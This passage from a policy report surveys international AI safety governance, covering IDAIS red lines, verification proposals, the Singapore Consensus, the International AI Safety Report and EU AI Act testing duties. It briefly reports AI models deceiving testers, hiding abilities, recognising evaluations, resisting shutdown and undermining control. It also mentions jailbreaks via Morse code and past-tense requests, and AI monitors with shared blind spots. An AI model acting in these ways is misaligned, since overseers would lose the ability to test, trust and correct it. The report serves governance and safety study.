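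The signatories also wanted governments to set red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must never have or show. The Oxford statement did not specify which capabilities or behaviours these should be. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Before releasing a system, developers would have to convince regulators that it would not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do this during training.

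### Beijing: five red lines

The definitions came from the second meeting, in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines and describes the list as incomplete. Testers still have to work out something about each one.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What testers would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether people must approve each copy or only the project as a whole |
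| Power seeking | Act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | Which increases are undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial, compared with books and the internet |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How to estimate the losses from a simulated attack |
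| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other lines | How to detect a model that is good at hiding its abilities |

The red line on deception protects the tests for the other four, because a model that can fool its testers could hide an ability to hack or to help build weapons. But a model that was very good at deception could also pass the deception test, so testers would need other evidence, such as records of its ordinary work.

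Under the Beijing statement, developers must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the company must then wait, whereas it could release the model if a regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous. An auditor's report of "no evidence" of a dangerous ability after three weeks with a model would probably not meet this standard.

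The statement also proposes international audits to determine whether countries' AI regulations meet global standards. Companies from countries that failed could lose access to world markets. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate, but only if the largest markets agreed to exclude those companies. Two of the largest markets, the United States and China, are also the countries that the auditors would most need to examine.

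Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, has questioned whether red lines are enough. In the presentation *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng contrasts preventing risks with "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI, and asks what would happen if an AI that can evolve learned to exploit human limitations. A fixed list of prohibitions is a weak defence against a system that keeps finding new ways to do harm, but regulators would find it much harder to test for symbiosis than for violations of such a list.

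### Which Venice text is final

The third meeting, in September 2024, produced the most detailed plan for verification, but there are two versions of its statement. Nathan Gardels printed the three main proposals in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. In that version, funds for safety research would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. The version in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives the share only as "a significant fraction".

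The AGORA text appears to be final, because it matches the English original that Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published on 18 September in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The official Chinese translation on the same page also calls for a significant share and gives no figure. Gardels does not explain the difference, but Noema may have received an earlier draft.

If so, the signatories weakened the funding demand late in the process. The Oxford and Beijing statements had both asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories also changed the definition of a safety case. In Noema's version, a developer has to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The final text sets a more demanding standard by requiring a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

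### Venice: from early warning to a safety case

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out how a government could enforce the red lines at home:

1. The developer registers its model with the national authority and tests it regularly for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model stays below an early-warning threshold, which is a level of capability suggesting that it may be close to a red line, limited testing is enough.
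3. If the model passes the threshold, the developer writes a high-confidence safety case. For the most advanced systems, this also covers how the company is organised, including staff incentives and who is accountable.
4. Independent auditors examine the developer's claims before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to verify them.
5. After release, the developer and the authorities monitor the model, record incidents and check that the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

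The statement says that states "should" require regular testing and independent audits, but only that they "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before a company trains a model further or releases it. A government could therefore follow every "should" recommendation and still let a company release a model whose safety case the auditors found unconvincing.

Early-warning thresholds have to be well below the red line because tests are imprecise and models keep improving. Suppose experts put the red line at 80 points on a 100-point test. Testers might underestimate the model by 10 points. Different prompts produced about that large a gap when the British and American institutes gave one model the same reading test. The model might also gain 15 points before the next test, so the threshold should be no higher than 80 − 10 − 15 = 55. This would catch dangerous models in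 time, but would also require a full safety case for some models that never come close to the red line.

The signatories wanted safety cases because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model", and they compared safety cases with the analyses that other safety-critical industries use. But a quantitative case for AI is very hard to make. To show by testing alone that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per task, at 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Aircraft engineers can avoid most of that work by combining the known failure rates of parts, but language models have no such parts. Two years after the Venice statement, METR judged that Anthropic's detailed argument about misalignment was still far from adequate to rule out misalignment.

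The audit proposal is easier to put into practice. It calls for access to staff, systems and records, similar to what Brundage and colleagues later proposed for their second level of assurance. The Venice statement does not specify who would pay the auditors or how long they would have.

The monitoring proposal includes automatic checks while the model runs. For example, a company might argue that an agent is safe because it can't reach the internet. Software could watch for a connection and shut the agent down if it found one. Such checks would protect only against dangers the safety case had anticipated, but they would stop a company from relying on an argument that was no longer true.

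### Venice: how states could check each other

The Venice plan would also create an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that every country adopted at least model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time the body could set standards for verification and help enforce them, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. The signatories wanted countries to recognise each other's safety frameworks, so that a company would not have to start again in each country. The joint exercises by government institutes show how much work this would take.

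States would use verification methods in two stages. First, a government would check domestic developers' test results and confirm that the safeguards described in their safety cases were in place. Later, governments might check each other. China and the United States could each verify that the other was enforcing its safety rules and had declared all its large training runs.

Checking another state is much harder. A regulator can order a domestic company to open its records but has no such power over a foreign laboratory, whose government may be helping to hide something. The signatories therefore called for research into verification methods that protect secrets, which could combine independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted several countries to develop these methods together and try to break them, because a government is unlikely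 to trust a method that only its rival has tested.

Governments, philanthropists and companies would finance a series of global funds to support this research. The statement argues that trusted verification has allowed rival states to make agreements before, despite wider tensions. It also asks states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

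### Is AI safety a public good?

The Venice statement calls AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is something, such as a stable climate, that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from enjoying. Countries and companies tend to underinvest in such goods because they benefit from others' spending whether or not they contribute.

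*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) identifies three difficulties with applying the idea to AI. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape blame. Safety research can also make AI more capable, so a country may not want to share it with a rival. Finally, safety requirements could hold back poorer countries that need AI for development. Some of the paper's co-authors, including Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have signed IDAIS statements.

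Sharing verification tools raises the same problem. A published method for confirming which model is running stays useful however many countries use it. But secret test questions lose value as more people see them, and a technique for drawing out a model's hidden hacking ability would help hackers as well as evaluators.

### Shanghai: red lines for behaviour

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the signatories called for safety assurance from frontier developers, commitments to verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in systems that are safe by design. They also said that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and were inclined to do so, whereas earlier statements had mostly described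 future dangers.

Most of the red lines drawn in Beijing concern what a system is able to do. A hacking exercise can show that a model has a forbidden ability without harming anyone. A red line for behaviour, such as a rule that a model must never resist being shut down, concerns what the model actually does. Outsiders can verify a violation from records of the model's actions, but verifying that a model will never break the rule is much harder.

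Behavioural rules allow useful abilities that can also cause harm. For example, a ban on unauthorised attacks would still let a company use a model to find and repair flaws in its own software, which a ban on the ability to find flaws would prevent. But if a company removes the safeguards or a thief steals the weights, the model will still have the ability and may no longer behave safely.

### London: national testing and a legal compact

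The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, addressed attacks by people using AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text of the statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, terrorists, criminals and others with minimal resources would gain some hacking capabilities that only states had possessed. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

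Their main proposal for evaluation was that each leading AI country should be able to test frontier models for these dangers. A test for biological risk would measure how much AI helps both experts and non-experts. Researchers usually measure this by giving one group the AI model and the internet and a comparable group only the internet, then comparing the results. A model that knows a lot of biology might help an expert very little but still help a beginner avoid common mistakes.

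Governments would also get early access to models that might greatly increase biological risk, under a scheme like the safety levels that biology laboratories use. More dangerous AI systems would get closer oversight, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

Governments and developers would jointly set capability thresholds for hacking. A model that reached one would need testing before release, and the company might have to delay its wide release while defenders fixed the flaws the model could exploit. The signatories wanted to put these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not specify whether this meant an international treaty, national laws or contracts between governments and companies. A contract might bind only the companies that signed it, while a treaty could take longer to negotiate than it takes to develop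 several new models.

Companies would also help set the thresholds for their own products. They know their models best, but have a commercial reason to set the thresholds high. Independent audits might have reduced that problem, but the London statement does not repeat the Venice proposal for them.

With national testing, a country doesn't have to trust a foreign evaluator. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can run the model on their own computers. But the company can't take the weights back once they are published, which is why the London signatories considered testing before release particularly important for such models. American testers would need the company's cooperation to test the model before release, and a company in a rival country may refuse. National testing therefore helps governments most with models from their own companies or from friendly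 countries.

### Documents that cite the dialogues

The clearest evidence of influence would be an official document that cites an IDAIS statement as the reason for a policy. A signatory's official role is weaker evidence, because the signatory could have carried ideas from the dialogues into government or from government into the dialogues. Similar wording is the weakest evidence, since two groups can reach the same idea separately or borrow it from someone else.

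A World Economic Forum article (2025) about behavioural red lines mentions that IDAIS explored a similar concept and published it in the Beijing statement. A footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, a United Nations agency, cites research on how to run AI safety dialogues. These citations show that people who work on international AI policy know about such meetings, but neither publication is a law or evidence that a government changed its rules.

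Only the participants adopted the Beijing and Venice statements. AGORA lists both as "enacted" by a multinational initiative, which readers could mistake for official approval.

### Signatories with official roles

There is stronger evidence that the projects share people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that many governments support. All four IDAIS founders are on the 14-person steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities. At least four other committee members have signed an IDAIS statement: Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Brian Tse and Xue Lan. Ideas could travel between the projects through these shared members. But because many of the same people helped produce the projects' documents, agreement between them is not independent support.

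Other signatories work for bodies that test AI or set standards. IDAIS lists Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, as a signatory in Beijing and Venice. Karine Perset, who signed in Oxford, led AI work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, signed in Shanghai.

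Lam and Hallensleben were well placed to use the Venice proposals on testing and audits, but their signatures do not show that they did, or that their organisations agreed with them. They may also have joined because they already held similar views, or may have brought their organisations' ideas into the statement.

The dialogues may also have influenced policy through the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. Yao, Xue Lan and Bengio took part in a session the association ran at the 2025 World AI Conference, where a Chinese official confirmed that institutions had set it up with government support. The IDAIS signatories therefore had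 access to people who influence Chinese policy. The public record does not show which of their proposals, if any, the association adopted because of the dialogues.

### Similar ideas in Chinese policy

Some Chinese documents contain proposals much like those from Venice. An action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference called for emergency response measures and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the conference began, so its statement is unlikely to have shaped the plan, but earlier statements could have. Concordia AI points out that it was unclear who would carry out the plan.

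A year later, President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent AI from escaping human control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about AI. The official summary of that year's conference, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), also covers risk warning, emergency response and human control. These measures resemble the emergency plans and early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. But governments use the same terms for floods and epidemics, and MIRI traces China's interest in global AI governance to at least 2017.

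The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 is a closer match. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 models against them. Tse and researchers from the laboratory also signed the Shanghai statement.

Even here, it is unclear who influenced whom. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing statement but two months before the Venice one. The Venice signatories may have taken the idea of early-warning thresholds from Zhou, or both may have drawn on existing company policies, which the Venice statement credits. Zhou may also have taken the idea of red lines from the Beijing statement.

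### What the organisers claim

Zhang has made the strongest claim that IDAIS influenced policy. In a comment that FAR.AI published in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS results and statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang knows Chinese AI policy well but helped found IDAIS, and the published comment names no policy. The comment also dates from the Venice meeting, so it can only cover the effects of the Oxford and Beijing statements.

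FAR.AI also reports that signatories presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the Beijing meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This account is good evidence that the scientists reached people in government, which is an achievement for an unofficial group. But the officials may only have been polite, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they planned to act on the proposal.

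Geoffrey Hinton's meetings around the Shanghai dialogue are better documented. Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, a top decision-making body of China's Communist Party. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Official summaries mention AI safety but not which dangers the participants discussed, so outsiders can't tell whether Hinton raised red lines or verification.

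IDAIS gave scientists direct access to officials, and its signatories took part in several influential projects. The dialogues plausibly made red lines and outside testing more familiar to policymakers, but the sources do not show that any government adopted an evaluation rule because of an IDAIS statement.

### When unofficial talks help

Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He credits them with helping to achieve several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash shows that unofficial talks can contribute to treaties, but it is one of the most successful examples, so it is a poor guide to how such talks usually turn out.

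*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on past cases and research on Track II talks to recommend how to run such meetings. It advises organisers to encourage participants to solve problems together instead of negotiating, and to keep who said what private. It also recommends choosing places that both the American and Chinese sides find reasonably neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and suggests inviting people from other countries so that the event feels less like a contest between the two. Repeated meetings can build trust, but bringing in new people spreads the benefit. Heide went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, so IDAIS is partly a test of this advice.

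The researchers also suggest publishing a summary. If American and Chinese leaders each think the other side does not care about AI risks, both may avoid safety measures for fear of falling behind. A joint statement could correct that belief.

Suppose each of two governments values the outcome at 3 if both require safety tests, 1 if neither does, 2 if only its rival does, and 0 if only it does. If p is the chance that the rival will require tests, a government can expect 3p from requiring them and p + 1 from not requiring them, so it should require them if p is above one half. A joint statement may raise each side's estimate of p, but probably only a little, since scientists don't control their governments. Reliable verification would raise it more. But a statement won't persuade a government that thinks it would gain at least 3 by skipping the tests while its rival ran them.

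Guest and colleagues warn that badly run dialogues could do harm. Participants might become more interested in powerful AI than in its risks, or reveal technical knowledge that speeds up a rival's work. People at home might accuse them of helping an adversary, which would reduce the influence of the people who care most about safety. Organisers can lower these risks by keeping the discussion away from military uses and technical details. But verification is technical, so a rule against sharing details could prevent the group from working out how a proposed check would work.

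### The limits of an unofficial consensus

A signed statement shows what the signatories agree on, which may not be what most experts think. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who will engage constructively and are keen to improve safety. This improves the discussion but leaves out many of the people who would object. Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans, which may limit what they can say. Those ties can also be useful, because ministers are more likely to listen to a well-connected participant.

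Gardels hopes that the "ethical weight" of disinterested scientists can counter the companies racing to build AI, but not all the signatories are disinterested. In Shanghai they included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI. Their signatures are valuable because they show people connected to developers agreeing that developers should have to prove their systems safe, though neither signature committed a company to do so.

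Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about what the risks are and how they would arise. The statement refers to the red lines from Beijing, which name specific dangers. But those red lines also use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", so someone else has to make the hardest decisions. Vague wording probably makes it easier for people from rival countries to sign, and harder to verify later whether a company or state has complied.

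Governments may also reject ideas that scientists from their own countries support. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, China can't accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States prefers to protect its industry from regulation. Both would therefore have reason to oppose the Venice proposal for audits with access to systems and records, at least if foreigners carried them out.

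The Venice signatories had partly anticipated this when they asked for verification methods that protect secrets. If such methods worked on the largest models, a foreign inspector could confirm a test result without seeing the weights, which would address the Chinese objection. They would not address the American objection, because a government that doesn't want to restrict its companies has little reason to let anyone check whether those companies comply.

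## The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The IDAIS signatories made demands of governments and companies. Some of the same people have led two larger projects in which experts have tried to agree on less contentious matters. The Singapore Consensus lists the problems that AI safety researchers most need to solve. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, reviews the evidence about AI's abilities and risks. Both cover safety testing in detail, which matters for verification because outside evaluators can use only the tests that researchers know how to build.

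### How the Singapore meetings reach agreement

Singapore hosted the first meeting on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Xue Lan, had drafted a text based on the first International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, academics and governments. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times to keep the points of broad agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the resulting paper, is dated 8 May.

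The second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, worked in much the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. The list includes nobody from the US government. All the contributors took part as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything.

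This process is useful for identifying problems that experts from rival companies and countries all regard as open, but less useful for deciding which to fund first, because contributors disagreed about priorities, as Casper and Mindermann acknowledge. They also point out that the contributors came from only some parts of the world and wrote the text in English.

Both editions cover technical research and leave policy aside. The 2025 edition has three parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth part on helping society withstand misuse and failures, and comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The 2026 edition also sorts the research priorities by policy area, such as biological security and child safety, so that officials can use them when funding research or developing standards.

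### What the contributors consider unsolved

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report conclude that testers can't yet show that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or will never behave in a particular harmful way. The 2025 edition cites a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after the model's release. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

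A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Better elicitation brings testers closer to the worst it can do, but Casper and Mindermann conclude that no established method can estimate a model's worst-case risk with high confidence.

The 2025 edition had a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement, which described three ways a test can be invalid. In a test of whether a model deceives people, the model might score well through test-taking tricks (weak internal validity) or behave differently outside the laboratory (weak external validity), or the questions might not measure deception (weak construct validity). The 2026 edition has no such section, but it asks evaluators to report the version of the system, how they drew out its abilities, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.

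Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is the most important addition for anyone checking a company's tests. The 2025 chapter on risk assessment had no section on it. By 2026, Apollo Research had found that Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The contributors therefore want evaluations that still work when a model has this awareness. They suggest removing clues that reveal a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during it, and giving outside evaluators enough access to detect and counteract the model's awareness. Nobody yet knows how often future models will recognise even a well-designed test.

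The two editions are almost the same on secure evaluation. Both recommend tests in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions, as in Google's pilot with AVERI. Both describe this as possible in principle and leave three problems open: deciding how much access each test needs, building efficient systems, and ensuring that audit results influence decisions. The 2026 edition adds that companies have not put into practice much of what is already possible. More research will not change this unless companies have a reason to use it.

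The chapter on verification uses the word in an engineer's sense, which is checking that a system meets its specification. A developer can do this alone, whereas an outside check of a company's claim needs someone else. The contributors discuss three methods:

- Adversarial testing finds many faults but misses others, especially when several AI systems interact. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars.
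- Mathematical proof could give numerical limits on failure like those for jet engines, but it can't yet do so for the behaviour of a frontier model. It is more promising for the software around the model, such as a program meant to keep an agent off the internet.
- Studying a model's internal workings might reveal deception, and some developers already do this as part of their alignment tests. It is unclear whether it works better than simpler methods.

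### Who checks an AI overseer

The 2026 edition also responds to a change inside AI companies, which now use AI to run safety evaluations and supervise other AI systems. The staff responsible may no longer understand how their oversight works. Casper and Mindermann say the central gap is that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned.

One proposal is to combine several layers of oversight and estimate how likely they are to succeed together. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one harmful action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a weakness, all three may miss the same 10%, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so a company would have to show that its monitors' mistakes were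 independent before relying on the one-in-a-thousand figure.

People can also recheck a sample of the overseer's decisions. By the rule of three, finding nothing harmful in 300 randomly chosen approvals would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1%. The check also works only if the reviewers can recognise harm, which becomes harder as AI does more advanced work. In the joint tests by government institutes, AI judges often accepted answers that people rejected, which gives some reason for concern.

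Casper and Mindermann warn that better AI oversight may not always make AI safer. A company might use the improved oversight to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap". They identify three limits of testing before release.

| Limit | Example |
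|---|---|
| A test may not measure what it is supposed to | Models can answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts |
| A good score may not carry over to real use | Models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but had similar benchmark scores |
| Testers can't foresee every failure | Users got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense |

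Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test. But tests can also understate how dangerous a model is, if the model recognises that it is being tested or holds back. A company therefore can't correct for these errors by adding a margin to every score.

Some failures appear only when people use a model. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. An evaluator confirming a claim about safe use would need records of that use as well as pre-release test results.

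Outsiders usually can't get those records. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose and the model's results on internal tests. The training data is useful to auditors because filtering it can prevent a model from learning some dangerous skills. Companies also use internal models that are more capable than the ones outsiders can study. Independent researchers can't build their own copies, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

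Bengio and colleagues found that few outsiders had assessed whether companies follow their safety frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit existed. They also found no established way to check a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it quickly became outdated. It reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A few months later, METR found agents completing easily checked software projects that would take experts days or weeks. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the report's account of capabilities is best read as a record of 2025. Its findings about the limits of testing have held up better.

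### Why the report makes no recommendations

The International AI Safety Report is the shared review of the evidence that governments requested at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated experts to its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the content. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and neither it nor the panel endorses any approach to regulation.

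This probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept the same evidence. China and the EU would struggle to agree on who should audit a company, but both can accept that a benchmark score is a poor guide to real behaviour. But a minister learns what is wrong with current tests without learning what to do about it. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a record of a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in February, Bengio suggested adding a set of policy options, with scientists describing the likely consequences of each and governments making the choice.

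The United States declined to endorse the 2026 report, though Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department, which was named on the 2025 report, gave no explanation when a journalist asked, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from another international project.

The refusal has little effect on the report's scientific value. Many of its writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft. But the refusal makes the report less useful as a common starting point for governments, since most leading AI companies are American.

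A newer UN panel of 40 scientists, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, might provide another starting point. When the panel presented its first report in July, the EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The American speaker emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

### Where governments have used the texts

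There is little public evidence that either text has changed a funding programme, a testing standard or official guidance. Bengio and colleagues list the 2025 Singapore Consensus among voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, but this is weak evidence of influence because Bengio helped lead both projects, Casper and Mindermann worked on both, and the Singapore text was based on the first International AI Safety Report.

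Governments have circulated the International AI Safety Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) introduces the report's findings and names Australia's representative on the panel. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. These are signs that officials know about the evidence, though they may not act on it.

Singapore is the most likely place to find a practical effect, because its government organises the Consensus. Digital Watch reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, described a national research plan that funds work on responsible AI and testing tools. The plan covers some of the same subjects as the Consensus, but Digital Watch does not connect any grant to it. Teo also described a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. Singapore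 passed that law in 2025, so the 2026 report can't have prompted it.

### Are testing standards premature?

Experts who agree that tests are unreliable can still disagree about whether to require them. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a private workshop for more than 20 specialists from at least six countries. The organisers' summary, *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*, concludes that formal testing standards "may be premature at this stage". The summary reflects some common views, but not every participant endorsed all of it.

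The workshop's reasoning was that researchers were still working out which risks to test for and how to measure them. If evaluators try different methods first, a later standard can draw on what they learn. The summary's interim recommendations are a shared research agenda, prizes for solving particular testing problems, and open sets of tests that several countries develop together.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case that supports this caution. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which these rules do not count. A law requiring a particular safety test could become outdated in the same way, because developers may train for the test or models may learn to recognise it. Companies would still have to run the test, and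 the public might take a pass more seriously than it deserved.

Supporters of mandatory assurance reply that serious harm could come before the science is ready. Casper and Mindermann write that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. They also argue that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but had too little market incentive to do so. Voluntary promises have an uneven record, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The IDAIS signatories called for compulsory outside audits as early as 2023.

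Teo seems to share parts of both views. According to Digital Watch's summary, Teo called for mandatory safety standards like the durability tests for IKEA furniture, so that customers don't have to check products themselves. But Teo also told the panel that badly targeted rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection. The furniture comparison could give the same false promise because, unlike a chair, an AI system may behave better when it detects a test, and its developer can change it after people have started using it.

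Both sides face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. In July, the UN panel similarly warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The two positions are closer than they appear, because "testing standards" can mean several things. The case for waiting is strongest against laws that fix a test's questions or passing score, and much weaker against duties to keep full logs, disclose how a test was run, report incidents and give qualified outsiders access. Those duties don't depend on knowing the best test, and they would produce much of the evidence researchers need to improve the tests. Even the workshop's summary accepts that governments could require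 companies to assess and report risks, and that developers must act when a model crosses an agreed threshold. It warns, however, that harsh penalties could discourage companies from reporting incidents, and suggests rewards such as certification or easier access to capital.

Casper and Mindermann likewise ask governments for more transparency and reporting from frontier developers, because researchers can't study risks that only the companies can see. A government could require these now and add particular tests later, as the methods improve. It would still have to decide how to handle a model with inconclusive test results, since companies will keep releasing models while researchers work on better tests.

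## What laws require of outside evaluation

Most lawmakers have so far chosen to require disclosure rather than outside checks. Among the main frontier AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China, only Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, requires an independent audit, and developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028. Elsewhere, outsiders test a model because its developer signed a voluntary code or invited them, or because a regulator uses its powers.

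### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train has this risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify who must run the tests, and an explanatory passage mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can comply by testing its own model. The Act does not require an audit or a public statement about whether one took place.

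Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe or if it could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

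A developer shows that a model is comparably safe to an earlier one mainly through benchmark scores and its own knowledge of how the two differ. It can therefore use its own results to avoid an outside check of those results. The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator reflects a real shortage, but it means the Code's main outside check could lapse when evaluators are most in demand.

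When outside evaluators take part, the Code gives them more access than ordinary customers get. They can see the model's internal activity, the probabilities it assigns to words and its written-out reasoning, and can test the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, or explains why it used no outside evaluator. The public gets at most a summary, published where it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

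Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that EU regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, can propose another way to meet Article 55, with or without outside evaluators.

### What the Commission can do

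The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can take four kinds of action:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the EU's panel of scientific advisers warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's interface or to source code.
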